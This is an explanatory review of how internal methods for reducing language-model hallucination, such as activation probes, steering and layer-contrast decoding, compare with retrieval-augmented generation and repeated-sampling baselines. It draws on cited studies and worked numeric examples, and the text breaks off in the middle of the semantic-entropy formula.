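# Retrieval-augmented generation as a baseline for methods that reduce hallucination from inside the model

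## Hallucination, internal methods and the simpler rivals they face

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. Its text reads fluently whether or not it is true. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is false or when the documents supplied with the question do not support it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, observe that even frontier models hallucinate on simple factual questions when they have no search engine or other tool.

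Internal methods for reducing hallucination try to catch or prevent false answers by reading or changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Some work instead with the predictions that can be computed from the activations at each layer. Simpler methods don't use the activations at all. One puts relevant documents into the prompt, and another asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. How much an internal method adds to what these simpler methods already achieve has to be tested, but many papers that propose internal methods compare them mainly with the unmodified model.

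### Factuality and faithfulness

Hallucination includes failures of factuality, which is agreement with the world, and of faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied text. An output can fail on one and not the other. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a failure of factuality with a model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the first practical telephone. Its example of a failure of faithfulness is a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the passage to summarise gives the Great Lakes region.

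*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and factuality with a passage that names the former holder of an office. Asked who holds the office today, a model that copies the name gives an answer that is faithful to the passage but false, while a model that gives the newer name from memory gives a true answer that the passage does not support. If the question is instead "who holds the office according to this document?", the old name is correct. A method that makes a model stick more closely to its documents may therefore raise faithfulness and lower factuality on the same question. Older work sometimes obscured this difference by treating the source text as the standard of fact, a practice that the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes but does not adopt.

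Papers also differ on whether a hedged error counts as a hallucination, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" when the year was 1985. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of them defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that the field should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own paper had done so. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things, and a method that only teaches a model to hedge will appear to reduce hallucination if hedged errors are excluded, but not if they are counted.

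### What the internal methods do

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, which much of the early work used, has 32. Each token has a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which each layer updates by adding to those numbers. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. These vectors and the intermediate results that go into them are called activations.

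A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a label, such as whether an answer is false. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple probes in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and turned its reference answers into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran every pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of each attention head (a component within a layer that moves information between tokens) at the last token. Then they trained one linear classifier per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance. The best classified 83.3% of the test pairs correctly, which slightly overstates its accuracy because it was picked as the best using those same pairs.

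Steering changes the activations that a probe only reads. Li and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes and computed a direction for each, for instance from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. While the model generated its answer, they added the vector ασθ to each selected head's output at every token, where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of activations along it, and α is a strength that the user sets by trial and error. Increasing α makes the answers more truthful but somewhat less helpful.

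A layer-contrast decoder leaves the activations as they are and changes how the model picks its next token. The best-known one is DoLa, which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, built on the idea that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers. At each token the decoder computes the ordinary next-token probabilities from the final layer, and also "early" probabilities by applying the same output step to earlier layers. It selects the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. Each candidate token w then gets the score

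log ( q_final(w) / q_early(w) ),

and the decoder throws out any token whose final probability is below a tenth of the front-runner's. Their example is the capital of Washington State. With invented numbers: suppose "Seattle" has probability 0.40 at both layers, while "Olympia" climbs from 0.05 to 0.35. Ordinary decoding picks Seattle. The contrast gives Seattle a ratio of 1 and Olympia a ratio of 7, and if no other token survives the cut, Olympia ends up with seven eighths of the probability. Whether a late rise marks a fact is another matter. As Huang's review points out, it can also mark a mistake in which the model is growing more confident.

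### What the rivals do, and what each method needs

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component uses the question to find passages in a document collection or on the web, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The retrieval-only baseline is RAG with no internal method. A model that answers from its parameters alone works closed-book. Retrieval can fail because the search finds the wrong passage, the passage is itself wrong, or the model ignores a good one.

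Because models usually choose tokens partly at random, repeated sampling can produce different answers to the same question. Self-consistency means sampling several answers and using their agreement either to choose the most common one or to score confidence. SelfCheckGPT, a detector from 2023, scores confidence sentence by sentence and needs no external database. According to *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), it assumes that grounded statements recur across samples, while invented ones contradict each other. Semantic entropy refines this approach by grouping answers that mean the same thing, then measuring how widely the samples spread over the groups. All of these methods rely on a single model's memory, so a misconception repeated often in the training data can recur in every sample.

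The methods differ in what they demand of whoever runs them, and a fair comparison has to keep these demands apart.

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Text in, text out | A document collection or search service | A search and a longer prompt |
| Repeated sampling | Text in, text out | None, or a threshold to tune | Several more answers, and a check on which agree |
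| Probe | Activations | Labelled answers | Very little |
| Steering | Activations, and the ability to change them | Usually labelled answers, plus a search over layers and strengths | Very little |
| Layer-contrast decoding | Predictions from intermediate layers | A validation set to choose the range of layers | Extra readouts at every token |

Users with text-only access to a model can use only the methods in the first two rows. When the weights are available, the argument for a probe rests on the last column. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) compared an internal detector with sampling baselines on models that call software tools. The sampling baselines had higher precision and overall accuracy, but the internal detector caught a larger share of the faulty calls without drawing repeated samples.

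### Flagging an answer and fixing it

Detection means flagging an answer as suspect, while mitigation means producing a correct answer or a refusal instead of an error. Papers on detection usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a random correct one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The detector ranks the hallucinated answer higher in five of the six possible pairs, failing only on 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

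AUROC measures only how well a confidence signal ranks answers, and using a signal with a respectable AUROC to filter out errors can still mean losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by declining the riskiest questions also removed 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28%.

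The label a detector predicts also matters. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and trained probes on five small-model variants to detect it, with AUROC above 0.98. The same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong, because the model sometimes recovers from the planted error and the probe's score does not predict when.

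Correcting hallucinations is harder still than detecting them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions. The best probe for each model reached an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. On the five larger models, a simpler signal, the probability that the model assigned to its own output, did better. The researchers then steered each model along the probe's direction at six strengths, and none of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a single wrong answer. They tested only small models and steered at a single layer and token position, so a better-designed intervention might have had some effect.

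A much stronger probe did not close the gap either in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which studied missed emergencies in clinical triage rather than hallucinations. The probe, on the model Qwen 2.5 7B, separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers missed 79 of 144 hazards. The best steering setting recovered 19 of those 79 and lost 4 of the 65 that the model had caught without steering.

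*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a counterexample. Models were given prompts that tied obligations to entities and asked which belonged to which. Steering toward the answer that a probe had decoded raised accuracy on all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average. The correct answer was in the prompt, which makes this an easier case for steering than a fact the model may never have stored. A detection score doesn't show whether an intervention will help. Only the model's answers after the intervention can show that, including any that were correct before and are now wrong.

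### One question through five systems

Suppose an institute replaced its director, Okafor, with Lindqvist last month, after the model's training data ended. A user asks the model who the director is.

The plain model answers "Okafor". The answer is false, and faithfulness does not come into it, because there is no source text.

Retrieval finds the notice of Lindqvist's appointment, and the model answers "Lindqvist", which is true and faithful. If an old staff page ranks first instead, the model may well answer "Okafor" again and cite that page.

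When the model is sampled ten times, nine samples name Okafor and one names somebody else. A majority vote returns Okafor, and nine out of ten looks reassuring as a confidence score. Sampling would have signaled a problem if the model had given a different name each time, which is more likely for an obscure institute than for a famous one.

A probe with abstention computes a risk score from the model's activations and compares it with a threshold. If the score is too high, the system declines to answer, which avoids the error but leaves the user without a name. Otherwise it answers "Okafor". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives some reason to expect a low score here. It concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, and that detectors work poorly when a false answer comes from the same recall process as a true one, as a well-remembered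 but outdated name would.

Steering changes the model's activations as it writes. The output may become a hedge or a different name, or it may stay the same. It will become "Lindqvist" only by luck, because the model doesn't contain that fact. If the appointment had happened a year earlier and been mentioned briefly in the training data, steering would have had some knowledge to draw on. This difference between missing and unused knowledge affects every comparison with retrieval.

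### Why beating the plain model settles little

A paper might report that steering reduced errors from 40% to 30% compared with the unmodified model. This drop could have several explanations. The most obvious is that the researchers found a direction for truth and pushed along it, but each of the others needs its own baseline.

Perhaps any change of the same size to the model's activations would have had the same effect. Adding a random vector of that size tests this. Basu and colleagues ran a similar test on a second model, built around named medical concepts that a user can switch off. Switching off the concepts tied to the hazard recovered 17 of 85 missed cases, while switching off random concepts recovered 26. Both interventions also made the model miss more than half of the cases it had correctly detected.

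A method's higher score may come from a change in how often the model answers. In Chuang and colleagues' results for the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, even though the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as true, and the plain model declined 38.1% of the questions, compared with only 8.2% with DoLa. A comparison at equal coverage, meaning an equal share of questions answered, rules out this explanation.

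If a method uses extra computation, that computation may explain the improvement, and the natural check is to compare the method with repeated sampling on the same compute budget. The same comparison is useful for probes, because a probe may be detecting uncertainty that already shows in how much the sampled answers vary. A probe may also be relying on differences in the text, if the hallucinated answers in the test set are longer, for example, or about rarer topics. A text-only control, a detector that sees the words or metadata but no activations, shows how well these cues alone predict hallucination.

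Unlike the other baselines, a retrieval baseline tests whether documents alone could produce the improvement credited to an internal method. If the method ran on a system that already had documents, running the same model with the same documents but without the intervention shows how much the documents contributed. If the method ran closed-book, a retrieval-only run shows whether retrieval would also have corrected the errors that the method corrected.

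## Retrieval as a baseline: missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A retrieval-only baseline measures how many of a model's errors disappear when the evidence is added to the prompt and nothing else changes. If an internal method corrects fewer errors on the same questions, anyone who can run a search has little reason to prefer it. However, documents can help whether the model lacks a fact or merely fails to produce it, while steering can help only in the second case, so the count may include errors that steering could not have fixed.

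### Closed-book, ordinary retrieval and a verified passage

A full baseline runs the same model on the same questions three times. The first run is closed-book, and the second uses ordinary retrieval. In the third, the experimenter skips the search and gives the model a passage already confirmed to contain the answer. Huang's review lists this among the ways to tell whether the search failed or the model ignored the passage, since both can lead to the same wrong answer.

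Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly closed-book, 78 with ordinary retrieval and 92 with verified passages. Retrieval removes a net 18 errors, and perfect search would remove about 14 more. The model gets the last 8 questions wrong even when the passage contains the answer, so these are reading failures unless the reference answers are wrong. Retrieval may have corrected 22 answers and spoiled 4 that were right before, which only a question-by-question count would show.

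Real test sets seldom come with a checked passage for every question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, approximated the verified run by sorting passages after the search. They counted a passage as sufficient if a reader could construct a plausible answer from it, whether or not that answer was true. They labelled 115 difficult pairs of question and passage by hand and found 63 of the passages sufficient and 52 insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 9 wrong answers with sufficient passages and 21 with insufficient ones, GPT-4o gave 8 and 8, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2 and 19. So most of the errors from Gemini and Claude followed a failed search, while GPT-4o's were divided evenly between search and reading. Newer models probably read better, but passages can be sorted this way for any model.

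Retrieval also changes how often a model declines to answer, which an accuracy score may not show. Joren and colleagues tested Mistral 7B with and without documents on Musique, whose questions require linking two to four facts, and HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions, some of which also require linking facts.

| Test set and condition | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musique, closed-book | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
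| Musique, with retrieval | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA, closed-book | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA, with retrieval | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

On Musique, retrieval more than quadrupled the share of correct answers but cut the share of wrong ones by only 4 points, because the model declined far less often. Larger models also declined less with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining every question to declining 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suspect that any context at all makes a model more confident. Two papers could test the same retrieval system and reach different conclusions about how much it helped if one counted correct answers and the other counted wrong ones.

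### Sorting errors by what the model knows

The three runs show what documents can do, but not how many of the errors an internal method could have corrected without them. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by sorting errors according to whether the model has the knowledge the question needs. They worked with three open models: Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

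The researchers first asked each model questions from two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, closed-book and with three solved examples in the prompt. Each model answered every question six times, once by always taking its most probable token and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted the knowledge as present if all six answers matched the reference and as missing if none did. On TriviaQA, the models got about two thirds of the questions right every time and about 30% wrong every time. On Natural Questions, the shares were roughly 31–35% and 60–64%. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between, and the researchers set them aside.

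Errors made despite knowledge were harder to collect because, by definition, the model had just answered those questions correctly six times. To produce them, Simhi and colleagues reworded the prompt. Some versions included a demand for truthfulness, some were written in the voice of a hesitant user, some contained a story with typos about a student who only needs to pass a test, and others looked like ordinary requests. Every version produced errors on some known questions, at rates of 3.7–6.4% in TriviaQA and 7.1–13.9% in Natural Questions. For instance, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

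The researchers then steered the models much as Li and colleagues had, at the 48 attention heads that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. They did this separately for errors made despite having the knowledge and errors made without it, tested on held-out questions, and repeated the experiment over three random splits. Across all models and prompt styles on TriviaQA, steering corrected 13.4% to 21.2% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only 4.7% to 7.5% of those made without it. The table gives the results for the ordinary-looking prompts.

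| Model, on TriviaQA | Questions wrong in all six tries | Errors on known questions after rewording | Steering corrects, knowledge missing | Steering corrects, knowledge present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.6% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 31.8% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 18.5% |

This pattern is expected if steering can bring out a fact already in the model but cannot add a missing one, and it is decent evidence that the six-answer test measures something real. It is much weaker evidence for steering as a remedy. The original prompt had already produced the correct answer to each of these "known" questions six times out of six. Returning to that prompt would therefore correct nearly all of the errors made despite knowledge, while steering corrected at most a fifth of them. A user doesn't know which questions to ask again, but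 could ask all of them in the plainer form.

The percentages also need weighting by how common each type of error is. Llama gets 5.2% wrong of the 66% of questions it has the knowledge to answer, which is about 3.4 errors per hundred questions, compared with 30.6 errors from missing knowledge. At the rates in the table, steering would correct about 0.5 of the 3.4 errors and 1.5 of the 30.6, or 2 out of 34 in total. Most of the corrections would come from questions where the model lacks the knowledge that steering is supposed to draw on. This rough estimate favors steering because it assumes that the system applies the right direction to each question and ignores correct answers that steering might spoil.

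Simhi and colleagues also measured how certain the models were when they erred despite having the relevant knowledge, using the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Depending on the measure, the model and the test set, between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low did well on errors overall but much worse on these confident errors, while probes did only slightly worse. A probe trained on extra examples of confident errors did better still, beating the existing methods by 1 to 5 points. These results support reading activations to detect errors, but they don't address correcting them.

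Anyone who repeats the exercise has to sort the questions again for each model, because models make different errors even on questions they both know. Among the questions that two models both knew, those that both got wrong made up only 9–16% of the questions that at least one got wrong. The researchers provoked the errors made despite knowledge, and errors that arise in normal use may differ. They also required exact matches with the reference answer, which was too strict in one of the 40 cases they checked by hand.

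### A ceiling for steering, and why it is soft

The invented model described earlier gets 40 of 100 questions wrong closed-book. If 25 of those errors reflect missing knowledge, steering can correct at most the other 15, which would bring the model to 75 correct answers. Ordinary retrieval does better, with 78. If steering corrected about 21% of those 15 errors, the highest rate in the HACK experiments, it would add 3 correct answers, for a total of 63.

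The ceiling doesn't measure how many answers both methods could correct. Of the 22 answers that retrieval corrected, perhaps 12 are among the 15 that steering could reach. In that case, steering could add at most 3 corrections to those from retrieval, and testing whether it does requires a run with both switched on.

The number 15 also depends on the label "missing", which may be wrong for some errors. Steering corrected a few percent of the errors that Simhi and colleagues had put in that group. Some of these corrections may be lucky guesses. In other cases, the model may have known the fact even though six attempts failed to elicit it.

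Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied this gap in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer would come, typically about 100 words, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question placed at the end. They counted the fact as encoded if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts at either task. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage, two of which gave the club and asked for the band.

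GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering without reasoning first. Letting the models reason before answering cut the failures to 11–12%. In models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and at most a fifth of those that were not encoded. For these models and this type of fact, most closed-book errors occur because the model fails to recall a fact it encodes. The test in *HACK* would count many of these errors as missing knowledge, and so would underestimate how many errors steering could fix.

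In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell sharply with model size, from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The models that Simhi and colleagues steered have 7 to 9 billion, so a substantial part of the knowledge in their "missing" group probably was not encoded. No model has encoded events from after its training data ended, so methods that work inside the model cannot supply the answer to questions like the one about the institute's new director.

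Calderon and colleagues' results also change how to read older work on rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a test set built by turning Wikidata entries into questions and recording how popular each entity is. Studies in this line found models weak on obscure entities, and researchers usually took that as a limit on what a model can store. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from obscure pages (94.5%) as from popular ones (99.5%), but recalled only 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Internal methods could therefore correct more of a frontier model's errors about obscure entities than the older account suggests. Letting the model reason before it answers could correct the same errors without documents or access to activations, so a steering paper on such a model should include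 a run with reasoning for comparison.

A retrieved passage can remind a model of facts it already encodes as well as supply new ones, so the gap between the closed-book and retrieval runs does not measure missing knowledge. The prompts that revealed the encoded facts held about 100 words of the right article with the answer left out, which is close to a retrieved passage that falls just short. Joren and colleagues saw something similar. Models often answered correctly with insufficient passages, even on questions they had got wrong closed-book. In some cases the passage supplied one link of a chain and the model knew the rest, or the passage cleared up an ambiguity in the question. Some correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. A run using on-topic passages with the answer removed would help to separate the effect of reminding the model from that of supplying the answer.

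### What makes the baseline strong

An internal method can easily beat retrieval that is run badly, and an author focused on the internal method may not notice the problem. The retriever is the first component to check. For HotpotQA, Joren and colleagues, who were not trying to optimise the search, retrieved the five top-ranked passages from a Wikipedia collection and judged only about 44% of the resulting contexts sufficient. An internal method that beat this system would have beaten one that lacked the evidence for more than half of the questions. For FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change over time, they used web pages hand-picked by the dataset's creators, and still only 77.4% of the contexts were sufficient.

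The query matters as much. Finding the city where a novel's author was born takes two searches, because the second requires the author's name. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of "agentic" retrieval, that a single search fails on such questions because the system fixes its query before any reasoning begins and cannot notice that the passages are useless and try again. In agentic retrieval, the model can search, reason, call another tool or stop at each step, and whatever it finds goes into a working memory that shapes the next query. Because such systems are widely used, a single search on the user's literal words is an outdated baseline. Huang points out that when a model searches repeatedly, a wrong name at the first step can send every later search after the wrong person, and the final answer will still look coherent.

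Adding more text helps only up to a point. When Joren and colleagues raised the context limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the share of sufficient contexts grew modestly, and raising it to 10,000 added almost nothing. Long prompts cost more and can also reduce accuracy, because models use a relevant passage better in some positions than in others. *FreshLLMs* (2023), the paper that introduced FreshQA, found that the number and order of search results in the prompt both affected accuracy. Its method, FreshPrompt, placed Google results in the prompt with a few worked examples, and it clearly outperformed the other search-based systems of its day on the 600 questions. FreshPrompt is now dated, but the arrangement of results matters for any retrieval baseline, so two systems with the same search engine can differ a good deal in accuracy.

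The prompt should include the date of each retrieved page whenever the answer can change over time. Otherwise, if a notice names Lindqvist as director and an older staff page names Okafor, the model has to guess which is current.

ASTUTE RAG has the model write down what it remembers, places these accounts beside the retrieved passages, groups the claims that agree, and resolves conflicts, using labels to track where each claim came from. The labels should matter because ten passages that repeat one article are not ten independent sources. Huang's review reports that adding them raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA, for an overall gain of 0.6. This effect is small and uneven, but it is comparable to some of the gains claimed for new methods. If only one system in a comparison has labels, their effect could therefore be wrongly attributed to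 the method being tested.

A strong baseline should also be able to decline to answer. Joren and colleagues trained a simple classifier on two signals, the model's stated confidence and a second model's rating of whether the context was sufficient, and had the system decline when the predicted risk was too high. In most tests, this gave higher accuracy on the answered questions than using confidence alone, with the same share of questions answered. The gain was more than 10 points for one model on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk. The same model gained nothing on Musique, probably because it got so few questions right. The classifier doesn't need the model's activations, so a probe that decides when a retrieval system should decline has to beat it, not just a system that always answers.

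### Where retrieval fails

Errors are most visible when the retrieved passage is insufficient. In the hand-labelled set, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.4% of the questions with insufficient passages wrongly and declined half. It should have declined nearly all of them, except those it could answer from memory. Training a model to do this proved hard. When Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to a fifth of the questions, the model declined less often than before.

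Misleading passages are harder to notice. A context can be sufficient in the sense used by Joren and colleagues and still contain a false answer, which a model that extracts answers accurately will repeat. Huang's review describes experiments in which researchers wrote a coherent account that contradicted a model's stored knowledge. When this account was the only outside source, models readily adopted its claims. Such an answer is faithful to the passage but factually wrong, so a retrieval baseline should report both unfaithful answers and factual errors. Replacing the verified passage with a plausible false one measures the risk directly.

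Retrieval also adds a source of instability. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often a model changes its answer when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, such as the order of the options or the wording of the question. Earlier researchers had paid such changes little attention because they barely affect overall accuracy, but they change many individual answers. On a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% with every version of the prompt, yet for about 60% of the questions it gave different answers to at least two versions.

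They then added retrieval to two tests built from Wikipedia, using a search method that matches words, and paraphrased each question several times. With retrieval, the model answered many more questions correctly however they were phrased. But for many questions to which it had always given the same wrong answer, its answers now varied with the phrasing. The search appeared to be the cause, because the questions with unstable answers were also those for which different phrasings had fetched different documents. An evaluation with only one phrasing of each question will miss this instability, and may credit retrieval with correct answers that depend on the phrasing.

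The study used only multiple-choice tests and fairly old models, and nobody checked that the automatic paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals. A word-matching search is also more sensitive to rewording than one that compares meanings, so a modern system's results may vary less. Still, running the baseline on several phrasings and reporting the spread along with the average is easy enough to be standard practice.

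Agentic systems add risks that a single search does not have. Mishra and colleagues list false statements that carry over from one step to the next, and poisoned memory, where bad material enters the system's notes and stays there. A longer loop gives the system more chances to recover from a bad search, but also to make new errors. Which effect is larger depends on the questions and on how many searches the system may make, so researchers should report the number of search and model calls next to the error rate.

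### Is retrieval a fair rival?

Researchers who work on internal methods can object that retrieval is an unfair baseline, because it gives the model new information, while steering can only use information the model already has. To them, the comparison is like testing people who use a memory technique against people who may look up the answers.

The usual reply is that users care about the final error rate. Someone who asks for a drug's maximum dose wants the correct number, whether it comes from the model's parameters or a web page, and would probably prefer the web page because they can check it.

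Whether a paper needs to compare its method with retrieval depends on what it claims. If it claims that a model has knowledge it fails to use, and that a certain direction in the model's activations brings that knowledge out, then retrieval is mostly irrelevant. The comparisons that matter are with other closed-book methods, such as using a plainer prompt or giving the model time to reason. If the paper claims that its method reduces hallucination in systems that people use, it needs a retrieval baseline, because those people can search, and closed-book comparisons alone don't justify recommending the method to everybody.

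The objection is also weaker for questions where the model has the knowledge, because a retrieved passage adds nothing the model has not already stored and the two approaches can be compared on nearly equal terms. Objectors could get the comparison they want by sorting questions as Simhi and colleagues did and running retrieval on each group. Simhi and colleagues did not test retrieval, so its effect on errors made despite knowledge is unknown. A passage that states the answer should work well, since the model can already answer those questions from a plain prompt.

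Some errors are hard to address without outside information. Ganesh and colleagues examined four detection scores based on the model's own uncertainty or on agreement between its answers. On three test sets, they checked whether each score differed between right and wrong answers, and between answers that stayed the same across prompts and answers that changed. At the 5% significance level, the scores separated stable from unstable answers in 11 of the 12 tests, but right from wrong answers in only 6. No score separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, where most errors recur however the question is asked. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such persistent errors call for checking against external facts or for better training data. Their tests averaged the scores over many answers, so a detector may do better on single answers than these results suggest. They also did not test probes.

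Saving time and compute is still a legitimate reason to use internal methods. A search takes time, and the retrieved passages make every prompt longer. Calderon and colleagues argue that knowledge held in the parameters remains essential for speed, fluency and combining facts from many places. An internal method that achieved most of retrieval's reduction in errors with a small fraction of the time and compute would be useful, and a paper making that case should report both measures for both methods.

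### Settings without a search

In some settings, retrieval is unavailable or is a weaker baseline. A model on a phone or a ship may have no connection and no room for a large document collection. A hospital or law firm may forbid sending queries to an outside service, although it can often search its own files. In live speech, even a fast search may take too long. Long answers are also difficult, because a page can contain dozens of factual claims and a separate search for each would be slow.

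Sometimes there is no useful document to retrieve, either because the fact is unpublished or because the task depends on material already in the prompt, such as the patients' details in the triage study by Basu and colleagues. In summarisation, the prompt always contains the source text, so a plain run and a verified-passage run are identical, and any unfaithful statement is a reading failure.

These are good reasons to develop internal methods, and a paper that relies on one of them should test the method under that condition. Trivia questions with answers in any encyclopedia are a poor substitute for a hospital's private records, because the model is more likely to have seen the trivia in training, which gives steering more knowledge to draw on. When search is unavailable, the remaining baselines are methods that use only the model itself, and the simplest is to ask it the same question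 several times.

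## Repeated sampling as a baseline: agreement, voting and their limits

Asking a model the same question several times gives it no new information. Every sample comes from the same parameters, so any improvement must come from making better use of what the model already produces. Internal methods also add no new information, so repeated sampling is a closer comparison for them than retrieval is.

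Repeated sampling controls for luck, as well as for extra computation and uncertainty already visible in the outputs. A steering method may appear to correct an error that was only an unlucky draw, when a vote over several samples would have corrected it too.

### Majority voting

Voting returns the most frequent of the sampled answers, so it suits answers short enough to match with one another. Take a question with two possible answers and a model that gives the correct one with probability p on each independent try. Five votes produce the correct answer if at least three samples are correct, which has probability

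10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

At p = 0.60 the three terms are about 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so voting raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.68. At p = 0.40 it lowers accuracy to 0.32. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and *Odds Law* (2026) gives a version that bounds the error. When p is above one half, the chance that a majority of n samples is wrong is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). For five votes at p = 0.60 the bound is 0.90, which is too loose to be useful, but for 201 votes it is below 0.02.

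With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote with less than half of the probability. If it has 0.40 and three wrong answers have 0.20 each, a vote over enough samples will return it. But if a single wrong answer has 0.45, taking more samples makes the correct answer less likely to win. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the chance that the vote is correct falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

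The gain from 0.60 to 0.68 applies to one question, not to a benchmark on which the model averages 60%. Suppose p is 0.80 on half of the questions and 0.40 on the other half. Voting over five samples raises accuracy to 0.94 on the first half and lowers it to 0.32 on the second, for an average of 0.63. If the model is right every time on 60% of the questions and wrong every time on the rest, voting changes nothing. The measured gain also depends on whether the plain run uses a random sample or greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding often gives the same short answer that a vote would choose, so voting can look better against a single random sample than against a greedy answer.

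A better selection rule than majority voting could recover more correct answers, but only if they are among the sampled responses. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured this on 150 questions with three models and 16 responses per question. The majority vote was correct 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the responses 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present in 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Even a perfect internal method that only picks among sampled answers could have corrected fewer than half of the wrong votes in this test.

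Existing selection rules fall far short of that. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) weighted the votes with six kinds of signal, separately and in combination, on eight models and five datasets with eight samples per problem. The weighted vote returned the same answer as a plain count in 98.5% of 65,576 comparisons. Where the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

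### Turning agreement into a risk score

Voting selects an answer, but detecting hallucinations requires a score. SelfCheckGPT computes one for each sentence of a longer text. The model writes its main answer and then several more samples. One common version uses a classifier trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. The classifier estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and the average over the samples is the sentence's risk score. For example, if the sentence "She was born in Lyon" in a biography gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 from five samples, its score is 0.70. The rest of the biography may score much lower, so a reader can see which claim to check.

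Semantic entropy scores a whole answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the usual procedure. The model produces ten samples with some randomness. A classifier then compares them, and two samples go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the version that needs only text, the probability p of each group is its share of the samples, and the score is

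H = −Σ p ln p,

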